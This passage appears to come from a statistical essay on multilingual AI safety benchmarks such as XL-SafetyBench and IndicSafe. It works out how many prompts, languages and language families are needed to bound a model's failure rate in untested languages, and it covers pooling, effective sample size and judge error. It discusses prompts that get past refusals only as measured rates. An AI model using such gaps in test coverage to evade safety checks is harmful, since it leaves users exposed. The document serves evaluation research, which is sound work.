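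The calculation assumes that the tester draws new prompts for each language. Many benchmarks instead translate one set into every language, so if the set lacks the kind of request on which the model fails, that request is missing in all of them. In the extreme case, the failures fall on the same 1% of possible requests in every language that has any. A set of 75 prompts then has a 47% chance of containing none of these requests, in which case every language would show no failures, however many the tester added. A clean result would therefore give no 95% bound. With 315 shared prompts, that chance is 4.2%, and the bound for ten languages is 38%, compared with 27% when each language gets new prompts.

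Testers can avoid this by drawing a separate set of prompts for each language from a larger pool, though this makes comparisons between languages less exact. Choi and colleagues partly follow this approach by using separate requests for each country.

### The average and the next language

None of these bounds assumes anything about how failure rates are distributed across languages. A tester who is willing to assume a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, can say more. The ten rates in XL-SafetyBench have a mean of 44.8% and a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. If the languages were a random sample from a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the average over all languages would be

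44.8 ± 2.26 × 6.8/√10,

which is 39.9% to 49.7%. The factor 2.26 comes from the t distribution, which is wider than the bell curve and allows for the fact that ten values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

The 95% prediction interval for one new language is

44.8 ± 2.26 × 6.8 × √(1 + 1/10),

which is 28.6% to 61.0%, more than three times as wide. Half of the tested languages themselves fall outside the confidence interval: English, Indonesian and Turkish are below it, and Korean and Arabic are above. With more and more languages the confidence interval would shrink towards a single value. The prediction interval would shrink only to about 31% to 58%, even if the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, because languages really do differ.

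Medical statisticians face the same choice when they combine studies of one treatment in a meta-analysis. Each study has its own true effect, as each language has its own failure rate. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, show that the average alone can mislead. They compared eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, whose results agreed closely, with 80 made-up trials whose results varied widely. The two sets had the same average effect and confidence interval, but a doctor would draw very different conclusions from them.

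Higgins and colleagues therefore proposed a prediction interval for the true effect in a new study. Its half-width is √(τ² + SE²) times a factor from the t distribution, where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and SE is the standard error of their average. Treating the ten rates as a single model's, as before, gives a τ of 6.4 points, an SE of 2.2 points and an interval of 29.2% to 60.4%. This is slightly narrower than the interval above because it removes the noise from the prompts.

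They also point out that nobody draws medical studies at random from a population of studies. Their model relies instead on the judgement that the studies are exchangeable.

The interval depends heavily on the standard deviation, and a sample of ten languages gives only a rough estimate of it. Assuming a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 4.7 to 12.5 points. If the true average is 44.8%, the range from 28.6% to 61.0% contains 99.9% of languages when the true standard deviation is 4.7 points, but only 81% when it is 12.5 points.

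In *Random effects meta‐analysis*, Partlett and Riley (2016) simulated 10,000 meta-analyses for each of many settings and checked how often the interval proposed by Higgins and colleagues contained the effect in a new study. With ten studies of equal size, it did so 94.6% of the time when the variance between true effects was ten times the sampling variance within a study, but only 88.3% of the time when the two variances were equal.

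In XL-SafetyBench, under the same single-model assumption, the variance between languages is about 7.6 times the sampling variance from 450 prompts per language, which is close to the favourable case. With 75 prompts per language, the ratio would be about 1.3, and a nominal 95% interval would probably contain the next language's rate less than 90% of the time. Too few prompts can therefore make the interval unreliable, even though the number of prompts affects the precision of the average less than the number of languages does.

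Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) explain part of the problem in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. When sampling noise is large compared with the real differences, the estimate of τ is often zero by chance, which makes the interval far too narrow. They also found that intervals can be correct on average even when individual ones are far off. In one setting, with five studies and large real differences, the most reliable method's intervals contained about 95% of the true effects on average. But 60% of the intervals contained more than 99% of the true effects, and a few contained only 20% to 60%. The individual intervals clustered around 95% only with about 100 studies.

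A developer with ten languages therefore can't assume that the range from 28.6% to 61.0% contains 95% of all languages. That claim requires a tolerance bound. If the rates follow a bell curve, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of languages have a rate below 44.8 + 2.91 × 6.8, which is 64.7%. Without the bell curve assumption, a claim of this kind requires 59 languages. The assumption therefore replaces 49 additional languages, and it does so by describing the highest rates, about which a sample of ten contains the least information.

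Little besides convenience supports the assumption of a bell curve. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* explains that the prediction interval is derived from that assumption, and describes the interval's use of the t distribution as an ad hoc adjustment. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 95% of the values in any distribution, bell-shaped or not, lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean. For the ten languages, that range would be 14% to 75%, even if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly. Higgins and colleagues considered intervals of this sort but called them impractically wide.

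The choice of scale also matters, most of all for the safest models, because their failure rates are low. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's ten failure rates have a mean of 2.8%, and fitting a bell curve to the percentages gives a prediction interval from about −4% to 9%. Fitting it to the log-odds instead rules out the impossible negative rates but raises the upper limit to about 18%. For the averages over all ten models, which are near 50%, the two scales give almost the same interval.

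### Conformal prediction for grouped data

Conformal prediction sets prediction limits without assuming that the data follow a bell curve. Its simplest form uses ranks, as does the argument that the next language has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding all ten tested ones. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) extends it to grouped data, such as repeated measurements on each of several patients. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) develops a related method with stronger guarantees. Here the groups would be languages and the measurements would be a model's responses.

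Suppose a judge gives each response a harm score from 0 to 100. A test with 450 prompts in each of ten languages yields 4,500 scores. Ordinary conformal prediction would treat all 4,500 as exchangeable with the next score and put the 95% limit near their 95th percentile. But responses in the same language tend to resemble each other, and the next response comes from a language outside the ten. Lee and colleagues instead assume that the languages are exchangeable with one another and that the responses within each language are too.

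Lee and colleagues give each of the k tested languages a weight of 1/(k+1), divided equally among that language's scores. The remaining 1/(k+1) goes to a score of infinity, to allow for a new language that is worse than any in the sample. The limit is the lowest score at which the weights, added up from the bottom, reach 95%. They prove that a response in a new language has at least a 95% probability of scoring within this limit, whatever the distribution of scores.

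With ten languages, 1/11 of the weight (9.1%) is at infinity. The observed scores carry the other 90.9%, which is less than 95%, so the 95% limit is infinite. On a scale that ends at 100, the limit is 100, which no score can exceed anyway. A finite 95% limit requires at least 19 languages, because 19/20 is exactly 95%. Adding prompts does not reduce that number, because it divides each language's weight into smaller parts and leaves the weight at infinity unchanged.

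The tester needs more languages to set a lower limit as well. Dunn and colleagues' two-sided 95% intervals need at least 39 groups. One of their methods, which builds an interval within each group and then combines the intervals, needs 79 groups with at least 79 measurements in each. The tester also needs more languages if they use some to fit a model that predicts the scores, because only the others can then set the limit.

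A tester could leave out the weight at infinity and take the 95th percentile of the observed scores, with every language weighted equally. Dunn and colleagues prove that this method becomes accurate as the number of groups, here languages, grows. Lee and colleagues show that with ten languages, a nominal 95% limit is only guaranteed to hold at least 86.4% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also compared the two approaches in simulations where the intervals were meant to contain the new value 80% of the time. With ten groups, the simpler method's intervals contained it 76.6% of the time. Their own method's intervals did so 85.5% of the time but were about a quarter wider. With 50 groups, both methods were within about 1.5 percentage points of the 80% target.

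The guarantee applies to a single response in a new language, which limits its use for safety. When the judge only labels responses safe or unsafe, the probability that one response in a random language is unsafe is the average failure rate over languages. A model that fails on 4% of prompts in every language and a model that fails on every prompt in 4% of languages would therefore both meet a 95% guarantee.

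The tester can get a limit on the failure rate itself by treating each language's measured rate as its only observation. The method then reduces to comparing ranks. If the ten languages of XL-SafetyBench had been a random sample, their highest rate, 57.0%, would be an upper limit for the next language's measured rate with 90.9% confidence. With 19 random languages, the highest rate would be an upper limit with 95% confidence.

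## Why related languages count for less than independent ones

Five of the ten languages in XL-SafetyBench (English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish) are Indo-European, and French and Spanish both descend from Latin. If a model often fails in French, it may well fail in Spanish for the same reasons. In that case, the Spanish result adds less information than a result in an unrelated language would.

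Relatedness does not affect the limits for languages drawn at random from a complete list, because those limits depend only on how the languages were drawn. But testers choose their languages, and their choices cluster in particular families. Indo-European languages make up half of this sample but fewer than a tenth of the world's languages.

### Galton's problem

In 1889, the scientist Francis Galton raised this objection to comparisons between societies. If twenty neighbouring peoples have the same marriage custom and the same rule of inheritance, all twenty may have inherited or copied both from one source, so they may not be twenty independent pieces of evidence that the custom and the rule tend to occur together. Linguists now call this Galton's problem, and Jäger (2026) works through a numerical example in *Computational Typology*.

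A claim from 2007 holds that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. Jäger compared the logarithms of the two quantities in 1,182 languages. Treating every language as independent, he found a correlation of 0.39, with a 95% range of 0.34 to 0.44. He then fitted a model that splits each language's values into a part shared by its family and a part of its own, and estimates a separate correlation for each part. The correlation was 0.58 between families but −0.07 within them, so a language with more speakers than its relatives does not tend to have more sounds than they do.

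The original correlation between a language's number of speakers and its number of sounds came from differences between families, so the 1,182 languages were not 1,182 independent tests of the claim. These differences follow geography, with languages that have few speakers and few sounds concentrated in Australia, Oceania and the Americas. Jäger concludes that some third factor, probably geography combined with historical accident, influences both numbers.

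Some correlations remain after accounting for how languages are related. In a sample of 422 languages, those that rely more on prefixes also tend to use prepositions instead of postpositions, which follow the noun. The correlation is 0.79 when the languages are treated as independent and 0.71 between families. It falls to 0.35 in a model of change along the branches of a family tree, but the uncertainty range still excludes zero.

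A safety tester could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose a model fails more often in ten Dravidian languages of southern India than in ten Romance languages, and the tester blames the long, many-part words of the Dravidian languages. The test covers twenty languages, but it compares only two families, which differ in many other ways.

### What five relatives are worth for an average

We can calculate how much information about an average failure rate is lost when the tested languages are related. Suppose that failure rates have the same variance σ² in every language and that the rates of any two languages in the same family have correlation r. This intraclass correlation is the share of the variance between languages that lies between families. If r is 0, family makes no difference, and if r is 1, all languages in a family have the same rate.

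The variance of an average of m rates is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by m². For m languages of one family, that sum contains m variances of σ² and m(m−1) covariances of rσ², so the variance of the average is

σ²(1 + (m−1)r)/m.

An average of n independent languages has the variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective sample size, the number of independent languages that would estimate the average equally well:

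n = m/(1 + (m−1)r).

With r = 0.5, five languages from one family count as 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred count as 1.98. Adding more languages from that family can never raise the equivalent number above 1/r, which is 2 here.

Relatedness reduces the effective size of even very large samples. *Phylogenetic typology* (Jäger and Wahle, 2021) covers word order in 1,626 languages from 175 lineages, 81 of which have only one language in the sample. If r were 0.5, each of the other 94 lineages would count for less than two independent languages, and the whole sample for fewer than 269.

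The result for the ten languages of XL-SafetyBench also depends on how the tester weights them. A plain average weights each language equally, so the Indo-European family gets half the weight. The most precise average gives less weight to languages with tested relatives.

| Intraclass correlation r | Worth of the ten, equal weights | Worth of the ten, best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
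| 0.2 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

With r = 0.5 and equal weights, the ten languages are worth 5.0 independent ones. If the tester had kept only one of the five Indo-European languages, the remaining six languages, each from a different family, would be worth 6.0. The four additional languages make the plain average less precise because they let the chance features of one family count five times. The best weights avoid this by giving each Indo-European language 5% and each of the others 15%. This raises the average failure rate from 44.8% to about 46%, because the Indo-European rates are lower on the whole.

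Dividing the standard deviation of 6.8 points by the square root of 5 instead of 10 also raises the standard error of the plain average from 2.2 points to about 3. The true figure would be slightly higher, about 3.2, because related languages vary less among themselves, which lowers the sample's standard deviation.

All this depends on r, which is hard to estimate from the ten languages because only one family has more than one language in the table. The standard estimate, which compares the variance within the Indo-European group with the variance between families, is 0.52, with a 95% range from 0 to more than 0.9.

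### Counting families in a tolerance bound

Replacing the number of languages k with 5.0 or 6.7 in the formula for a tolerance bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/k), does not give a valid bound on the share of languages that could exceed the highest tested rate. The results would be 45.1% and 36.2%, but an effective sample size is correct only for the purpose it was calculated for. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (Bartoszek, 2015) compares several definitions for related species, and only one of them is for an average.

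The tolerance bound depends on the probability that every tested language has a failure rate below a threshold, and the correlation r doesn't determine this probability. With r = 0.5, high failure rates could always affect whole families, so that either all five Indo-European languages are above the threshold or none is. Testing all five would then provide no more information than testing one, so the ten languages would count as six and the bound would be 39.3%, making the figure of 36.2% too low. With the same r, high rates could instead occur in single languages regardless of family, in which case all ten would count separately and the bound would be 25.9%.

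The tester can get a valid bound by using one randomly chosen language from each family. If the six tested families are exchangeable with the untested ones, the chance of missing every high-failure language is (1−q)^6, which gives a 95% upper bound on q of 39.3%, whatever the correlation within families. The highest failure rate in the running example is still Arabic's 57.0%, because Arabic is the only Afro-Asiatic language tested and so always stays in the sample. The chance that a language from a new family exceeds all six is 1 in 7, or 14.3%, compared with 1 in 11 for ten exchangeable languages. The tester would need 59 families to bring the upper bound below 5%.

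In this bound, unlike the earlier one, q is the share of high-failure languages when every family has the same weight, so a family of a thousand languages counts no more than Basque, which has no known relatives. If high-failure languages were concentrated in a few very large families, far more than 39.3% of all languages could be above the limit.

Taking one language per family does not guarantee independence either. Linguists have sampled this way for decades, and *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) reviews the difficulties. One well-known sample of 50 languages allowed at most one from each family and each cultural area, but it included Ingassana, Maasai and Songhai, three African languages that some linguists place together in a Nilo-Saharan family. Which languages are grouped into a family depends partly on how much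 research linguists have done, and their methods may be unable to detect older relationships at all.

### Relatedness on a tree

A single correlation for all pairs of languages within a family is crude. As Jäger points out, it makes Spanish as close to Greek as to Portuguese. It also treats Mongolic, whose languages separated 700 to 800 years ago, like Afro-Asiatic, whose languages began to separate more than 10,000 years ago. Biologists deal with the same problem in species by using a family tree whose branch lengths represent time or the amount of change.

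The simplest model of how a trait changes along such a tree is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. Starting from its value at the root, the trait drifts up or down along each branch, with variance proportional to the branch's length. Where a branch splits, both descendants start from the same value and then drift independently.

Two languages therefore resemble each other only because of the drift that happened before they split. Their covariance is proportional to the length of the path they share from the root. If every language is at distance 1 from the root, the correlation between two languages equals this shared length.

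Suppose, with invented lengths, that English and German share 0.7 of the path, French and Spanish share 0.8, every other pair of Indo-European languages shares 0.5, and languages of different families share nothing. Under the best weights, the five Indo-European languages then count as 1.6 independent languages, slightly fewer than the 1.7 they would count as if every pair had a correlation of 0.5. Hindi, which has no close relative in the sample, gets 27% of the family's weight. English and German get 19% each, and French and Spanish get 17% each.

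Jäger treats his tree as a description of how similar languages can be expected to be, whether or not it is historically accurate. The model has to be read the same way for safety tests, since the ancestor of these languages had no failure rate. Whether failure rates follow the tree at all is an empirical question.

Pagel's lambda, a statistic from evolutionary biology, measures how closely a trait follows the family tree. It multiplies every shared length by a number λ between 0 and 1 and leaves the total distance from the root unchanged. At λ = 1 the correlations are those of the tree, and at λ = 0 all languages are independent. With λ = 0.5, the correlation between French and Spanish in the example would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The analyst chooses the λ that makes the observed values most probable. According to Macklin-Cordes and Round, this estimate is unreliable with fewer than 20 languages,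 so it is unsuitable for the running example and most multilingual safety benchmarks.

Linguists disagree about language family trees, especially the oldest branches, but Macklin-Cordes and Round argue that an analyst can't avoid using one. Treating languages as independent means assuming a tree in which every branch starts at the root, so that Spanish is no closer to French than to Korean. A rough tree is probably more accurate, and the analyst can repeat the calculation with several trees to see whether the answer changes. In their study of 216 Australian languages, 72.7% had a certain contrast between consonants. Two ways of weighting the languages by relatedness gave 76.1% and 70.5%, and using 100 alternative trees barely changed either figure.

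Under Brownian motion, adding languages may never pin down the overall mean, as Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, proved. Suppose k branches leave the root, the shortest of them has length t, and the distance from the root to the present is T. Every language below a given first branch shares that branch's drift, which has a variance of at least σ²t, where σ² is now the variance per unit of length. Averaging over more of its descendants does nothing to remove it. The variance of the estimated mean is therefore at least σ²t/k. A single language has variance σ²T, so the effective sample size is at most

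kT/t.

The earlier limit of 1/r is the case of a single first branch whose length is a share r of the total. In Ané's examples, 25 plant species counted as 5.54 independent ones for estimating their mean flower size, and 49 mammal species on another tree counted as only 6.11. In both cases, 15 species chosen to cover as many of the early branches as possible counted for nearly as much as the full set.

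The limit applies to estimates of the mean of the process that produced the languages, which is what a claim about untested families depends on. If a developer has tested every language on a fixed list, the limit doesn't apply to the average over that list, however closely related the languages are.

Testing more languages from the same family also helps estimate how much languages differ within a family. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein pointed out in 1985 that any difference between two sister species must have arisen after they split, so it is independent of differences elsewhere in the tree. Likewise, the difference in rates between French and Spanish is separate evidence from the difference between English and German, even though the four rates are not independent.

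Jäger uses a variant of Brownian motion in which a trait is always pulled back towards a long-term average. Old similarities therefore fade, and the correlation between two languages shrinks as the distance between them on the tree grows. For both of his data sets, a model that included the tree fit clearly better than one with families alone, but going from independent languages to families had improved the fit more.

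### Contact between neighbours

Languages also become alike through contact, as speakers borrow words, sounds and constructions from neighbouring languages, related or not. Albanian, Greek, Romanian and Bulgarian, all spoken in the Balkans, come from different branches of Indo-European but have grown similar in many ways. Some linguists also include Turkish, which belongs to another family, in this group.

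Daumé (2009), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Areal Linguistics*, built a model in which each feature of a language, such as the order of verb and object, comes either from the language's ancestors or from the area it belongs to. The model estimates which source is more likely. It also infers the number of areas from the data, with each area extending at most 1,000 kilometres from its centre. Among 73 Indo-European languages, it found a group that largely matches the Balkans. In a worldwide sample, it grouped Telugu (Dravidian) with Bengali (Indo-European) and several languages from two other families.

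Contact can make languages from different families dependent. Japanese and Korean count as separate families in the running example, but their speakers have been neighbours for many centuries. If their failure rates also had a correlation of 0.5, the ten languages would be worth 6.0 independent languages under the best weights, down from 6.7. For a tolerance bound, a cautious tester would treat the two as one group, which leaves five groups and raises the limit from 39.3% to 45.1%.

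Statisticians find contact between languages harder to model than descent. A family tree only splits, while contact links branches that had already separated, and some of the languages involved have died out without descendants. Macklin-Cordes and Round note that biologists have the same problem with bacteria, which pass genes directly to one another, and have no solution as good as the one for trees. Some linguists suspect that the whole world is in effect one contact area, in which case no set of languages would be fully independent.

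### Relatives from a language model's point of view

Human languages are alike because of descent and contact. A language model's failures in two languages might be correlated for other reasons, such as a common script, similar training text, or safety training that covered both or neither. The test itself can also make results dependent on each other. For example, a weakness in Gaikwad's translation model could have affected all five failure rates outside English.

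Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026), in *Similarity All The Way Up*, provide some evidence that descent is nevertheless a reasonable first guess. They gave 12 language models 7,500 sentences in each of 38 Indo-European languages and recorded the models' internal representations, which are the lists of numbers a model converts text into. They measured how much these representations differed between each pair of languages, then built a tree by joining the most similar languages step by step. They compared this tree with a published one that other researchers had derived from vocabulary.

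The two kinds of tree largely agreed, and the Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages mostly formed their own groups. Script had some influence, since Slavic languages written in Cyrillic formed a separate cluster from those written in Latin letters. But Hindi and Urdu stayed together although they use different scripts, and Persian was next to the languages of northern India rather than next to Arabic. Some groupings were wrong, such as Greek with Welsh in several models.

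Among eight of the models, those whose trees matched the published tree more closely also scored higher on a multilingual reasoning test. The rank correlation was about 0.8 on two of the three measures of fit, but weak and not statistically significant on the third and strictest.

Rakshit and colleagues did not test safety. A model could represent French and Spanish almost identically and still refuse harmful requests in only one of them, if its developer had added refusal training only in that language. The experiment also covers only one language family, so it can't show whether differences between families matter more than differences within them, and the models it used are much older and smaller than current chatbots.

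Closely related languages do not clearly have similar failure rates in XL-SafetyBench. English and German belong to the same branch of Indo-European but differ by 9.4 percentage points, while German and Hindi, from distant branches, differ by 1.7. Rates differ more by script than by family. The mean rate is 41.4% in the six languages written in Latin script and 50.0% in the other four, a gap of 8.6 points, compared with 4.6 points between the Indo-European languages and the rest. With so few languages and several ways to group them, the 8.6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

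The result still depends on how the languages are grouped. If languages with the same script had a correlation of 0.5 and languages with different scripts were independent, the ten would count as 4.0 independent languages under equal weights and 5.7 under the best weights. Both figures are lower than when the languages are grouped by family. A tester who doesn't know which kind of relatedness matters can calculate the effective sample size for each and report the lowest.

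### Twelve languages of South Asia

Only a safety test that covers many related languages can show directly how safety failures correlate across them. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 languages: eight from the Indo-Aryan branch of Indo-European, including Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and four Dravidian ones, including Tamil and Telugu. Native speakers translated the same 500 English prompts into each language. The prompts covered subjects such as caste, religion and health, and 125 of them were harmless. The language model GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

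Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's main result is that all 12 versions of a prompt received the same label from the same model in only 12.8% of cases. They conclude that safety training does not carry over reliably from one language to another. At first sight, the figure also suggests that even closely related languages are nearly independent, which would mean that Galton's problem hardly matters for safety.

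The figure can't support that conclusion, because agreement among all 12 labels is a strict standard. If each language independently received a prompt's usual label 84% of the time, all 12 labels would match in only about 12.8% of cases. A change from "safe" to "refusal" also counts as a disagreement, although neither label is a failure.

Errors by the judge further lower the 12.8% figure. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked 400 responses and found that the judge had labelled 33 unsafe ones safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe, an error rate of 12%. If errors occurred at that rate independently in every language, a model that behaved identically in all 12 would still show full agreement on only about 22% of prompts. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also give each model a consistency score, from 58.0% for Mistral 7B to 84.8% for Grok-3. These scores must measure something looser than full agreement, since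 even the lowest is well above 12.8%.

The effective sample size depends on how failure rates correlate across languages, not on how often languages agree on single prompts. A model might fail on 20% of prompts in each of the 12 languages, but on a different 20% each time. Agreement on single prompts would then be poor, even though the failure rate in one language would perfectly predict the rate in the others. Conversely, if a model fails on very few prompts in any language, most prompts get the same label everywhere, even if the failure rate is five times higher in one language than in another.

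The spread of rates between the languages is more informative. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report how much each model's share of responses labelled safe varied across the 12 languages. The standard deviation ranged from 4 percentage points for Qwen 1.5 to 14 for Cohere's Command A. Related languages from one region can therefore differ considerably, and a good result in Hindi does not guarantee one in Odia, another Indo-Aryan language. Refusals and ambiguous answers were especially common in Odia and Punjabi, which are Indo-Aryan, and in Kannada, which is Dravidian, while Hindi and Marathi had more safe responses. This pattern fits differences in the amount of available text better than differences in descent.

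Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's paper does not give a value for r, because it does not report how failure rates correlate between languages. Its two language families have also been in contact for so long that linguists treat South Asia as a single linguistic area. Estimating r requires failure rates from several languages in each of many families, with comparable prompts and a judge that makes few errors in any of the languages. Three languages from each of six families would give a better estimate of r than XL-SafetyBench's selection, which has five languages from one family and one from each of five others.

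## Hierarchical models that pool across language families

If languages of one family tend to have similar failure rates, a tester can predict the rate in an untested language partly from its tested relatives. Statisticians do this with a hierarchical model, which treats languages as members of families and families as members of a larger population, and estimates how much rates vary at each level. The model can also predict the rate in a language from an untested family. That prediction depends mainly on how much families differ, which can be estimated only poorly from a benchmark covering six families.

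### Building the model

The first step is to model the number of unsafe responses to n prompts in a given language. If the prompts are independent, this number follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The chance of heads corresponds to the failure rate p in that language.

The second step describes how p varies:

log-odds of p = μ + f + l.

μ is the overall mean, f is an effect shared by all languages in a family, and l is an effect specific to each language. The model assumes that family effects follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ_f, and that language effects follow another with standard deviation σ_l. The variances add, so the variance between languages is σ_f² + σ_l², and the intraclass correlation is σ_f²/(σ_f² + σ_l²).

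The third step allows for the prompts. Most benchmarks translate one set of prompts into every language, and a request that gets past a model's refusals in Malay will often do so in Korean too. For a single response, the model therefore becomes

log-odds of failure = μ + f + l + c,

where c is the effect of the prompt, again with a standard deviation of its own. Keller and colleagues separated questions from repeated answers in much the same way, and item response models go further by letting prompts differ in how sharply they separate one language from another.

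A model that leaves out the prompt effect overstates the certainty of the overall mean and understates the certainty of differences between languages. Unusually effective prompts raise the count in every language, so the overall mean varies more across prompt sets than the binomial distribution implies. Differences between languages vary less than it implies, because every language is tested with the same prompts. The model therefore attributes too much of those differences to chance and underestimates how much languages differ.

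The prompt effect has to match the design of the test. In XL-SafetyBench, each request has three rewordings, and half of the kinds of harm appear in all ten countries. A model of these data would therefore need one effect for each request and another for each kind of harm.

Including prompt effects also changes what μ means. Suppose the log-odds for a typical prompt are −3, a failure rate of 4.7%, and the prompt effects have a standard deviation of 2. The failure rate over the whole set is then 13%, because the few prompts that often cause failures raise the average more than the many that rarely do lower it. In *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects*, an article on multi-country surveys, Bryan and Jenkins draw the same distinction between an effect for one particular case and an effect averaged over all cases. A safety claim needs the average, so the calculations below use the log-odds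 of the failure rate over the whole set and need no prompt effect.

### Partial pooling

A tester can estimate the rate in each language in three ways. No pooling uses only that language's own data. Complete pooling gives all languages the same rate, as if the differences between them were noise. Partial pooling, which a hierarchical model does, is a compromise that moves each language's estimate towards the mean of the others, and moves it further if the language has few prompts.

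Leaving families aside for the moment, let x be the measured log-odds in one language, τ the between-language spread in log-odds, and s the standard error of x. The partially pooled estimate is

μ + w(x − μ), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The squared standard error s² is roughly 1/(np(1−p)). If a single model had produced the ten rates in XL-SafetyBench, μ would be about −0.21 and τ about 0.26. The table applies the formula to three of the ten languages, first with 450 prompts and then with 75, keeping the rates the same.

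| Estimate | English | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 34.5% | 47.9% | 57.0% |
| Partial pooling, 450 prompts | 35.7% | 47.5% | 55.6% |
| Partial pooling, 75 prompts | 39.1% | 46.5% | 51.6% |
| Complete pooling | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |

With 450 prompts, a language's own data get a weight of about 0.88, so its estimate changes little. With 75 prompts, the weight falls to about 0.55, and the estimates for English and Arabic move almost halfway to the mean, while the estimate for Japanese, which was already near the mean, moves little.

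Partial pooling helps most when a language shows no failures. With no failures in 75 prompts, the language's own data give an estimated rate of 0% and log-odds of minus infinity, but 75 prompts are too few to justify that estimate. If log-odds in other languages average −3 with a spread of 1.22, partial pooling puts the rate at about 1%, with a 95% upper limit of 3.5%, compared with 3.9% from the 75 prompts alone.

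Partial pooling reduces the typical error across languages by moving extreme estimates towards the average. This can make the worst language look better than it is. For example, if a tester has only 75 prompts in Arabic, the language with the highest rate, and the true rate is 57%, the pooled estimate of 51.6% is too low. A tester who reports pooled estimates should therefore report the unpooled rates beside them, especially for the languages with the highest rates.

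With families added, the model pools in two stages. The estimate for French moves towards the average of the tested Indo-European languages, and that average moves towards the overall mean. The estimate for a language with no tested relatives moves directly towards the overall mean.

### Predicting an untested language

An invented model has a mean log-odds of failure of −3, a family standard deviation of 1 and a language standard deviation of 0.7. We assume for now that the tester knows these three numbers exactly. A language at the mean has a failure rate of 4.7%. The average rate over all languages is higher, about 8%, because at rates this low a step up in log-odds raises the rate more than an equal step down lowers it.

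For a new language from an untested family, the tester knows neither the family effect nor the language effect. The variance of its log-odds of failure is therefore 1² + 0.7² = 1.49, and the standard deviation is 1.22. On a bell curve, 95% of values lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, so the upper limit is −3 + 1.645 × 1.22 = −0.99 in log-odds, or a failure rate of 27%.

A new language from a tested family has relatives that reveal part of the family effect. Suppose that m languages of the family have average log-odds a, and that each has enough prompts for its own rate to be practically exact. The average a differs from μ because of the family effect, but also because of chance differences between those m languages. The best estimate of the family effect is therefore only a share of the difference, w(a − μ), with

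w = σ_f²/(σ_f² + σ_l²/m).

This leaves a variance of σ_f²(1 − w) in the family effect, and the new language's own effect adds σ_l². With five tested languages, w is 0.91, so the family effect's remaining variance is 0.09 and the total variance is 0.58. If the five languages average −3, the upper limit is −3 + 1.645 × 0.76 = −1.75, or 15%.

The untested family has the higher limit because its family effect could take any value in the population. Testing related languages removes nearly all of that uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about the new language's own effect, so even with unlimited tested relatives the limit would fall only to 14%.

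The table repeats the calculation for other family standard deviations, with the tested relatives always averaging −3.

| Tested languages in the family | σ_f = 0.5 | σ_f = 1 | σ_f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 27% | 62% |
| One | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| Five | 15% | 15% | 15% |

If no related language has been tested, the limit rises from 17% to 62% as σ_f increases, so the tester needs to know σ_f accurately. With five tested relatives, the limit hardly depends on σ_f.

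The upper limit on the predicted failure rate isn't always lower for a language from a tested family than for one from an untested family. If the tested family's five languages averaged −1.5 in log-odds, a failure rate of 18%, the limit for a sixth would be 41%. Testing related languages narrows the range of predicted rates, but those rates can still be high.

If the ten rates in XL-SafetyBench are again treated as coming from a single model, the estimates are 0.21 for σ_f and 0.19 for σ_l. With these estimates, and allowing for uncertainty in the overall mean, the upper limit is 51% for another Indo-European language and 58% for a language from an untested family. But the ten rates are also compatible with a σ_f of 0.5, which raises the limit for an untested family to 69% and leaves the Indo-European limit at 51%.

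### How many families it takes

The standard estimate of σ_f takes the variation between tested families and subtracts what language effects and noise alone would produce. With few families, the remainder is often zero by chance. Suppose a tester samples one language from each of six families in the invented population and knows that σ_l is 0.7. The estimate of σ_f is zero in about 10% of such samples, although the true value is 1. With three families, it is zero in 28%. When the estimate is zero, the tester would set the limit for an untested family at about 14% instead of 27%.

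Social scientists have studied the same problem in international surveys, which question thousands of people but seldom cover more than 30 countries. Respondents correspond to prompts, and countries to language families. In *How Many Countries for Multilevel Modeling*, Stegmueller (2013) compared classical and Bayesian methods on simulated surveys of 5 to 30 countries with 500 people in each. Based on the results, he urged caution with classical methods when there are fewer than 10 or 15 countries.

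That threshold is too optimistic for predictions about an untested language family. As Bryan and Jenkins point out, Stegmueller looked almost entirely at the effects of known characteristics, such as a country's policies, and did not discuss the estimated variance between countries. Predictions for a new country or language family depend on that variance.

Bryan and Jenkins ran larger simulations, modelled on data about women's employment and working hours in 26 European countries. They simulated 1,000 people per country and varied the number of countries from 5 to 100. They repeated each setting 10,000 times for hours worked and 5,000 times for whether a woman was in the labour force. They conclude that surveys with many people but few countries can reliably estimate the effects of personal characteristics, but that their estimates of country effects are likely to be unreliable. For a safety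 test, this means that thousands of prompts per language cannot make up for having too few language families.

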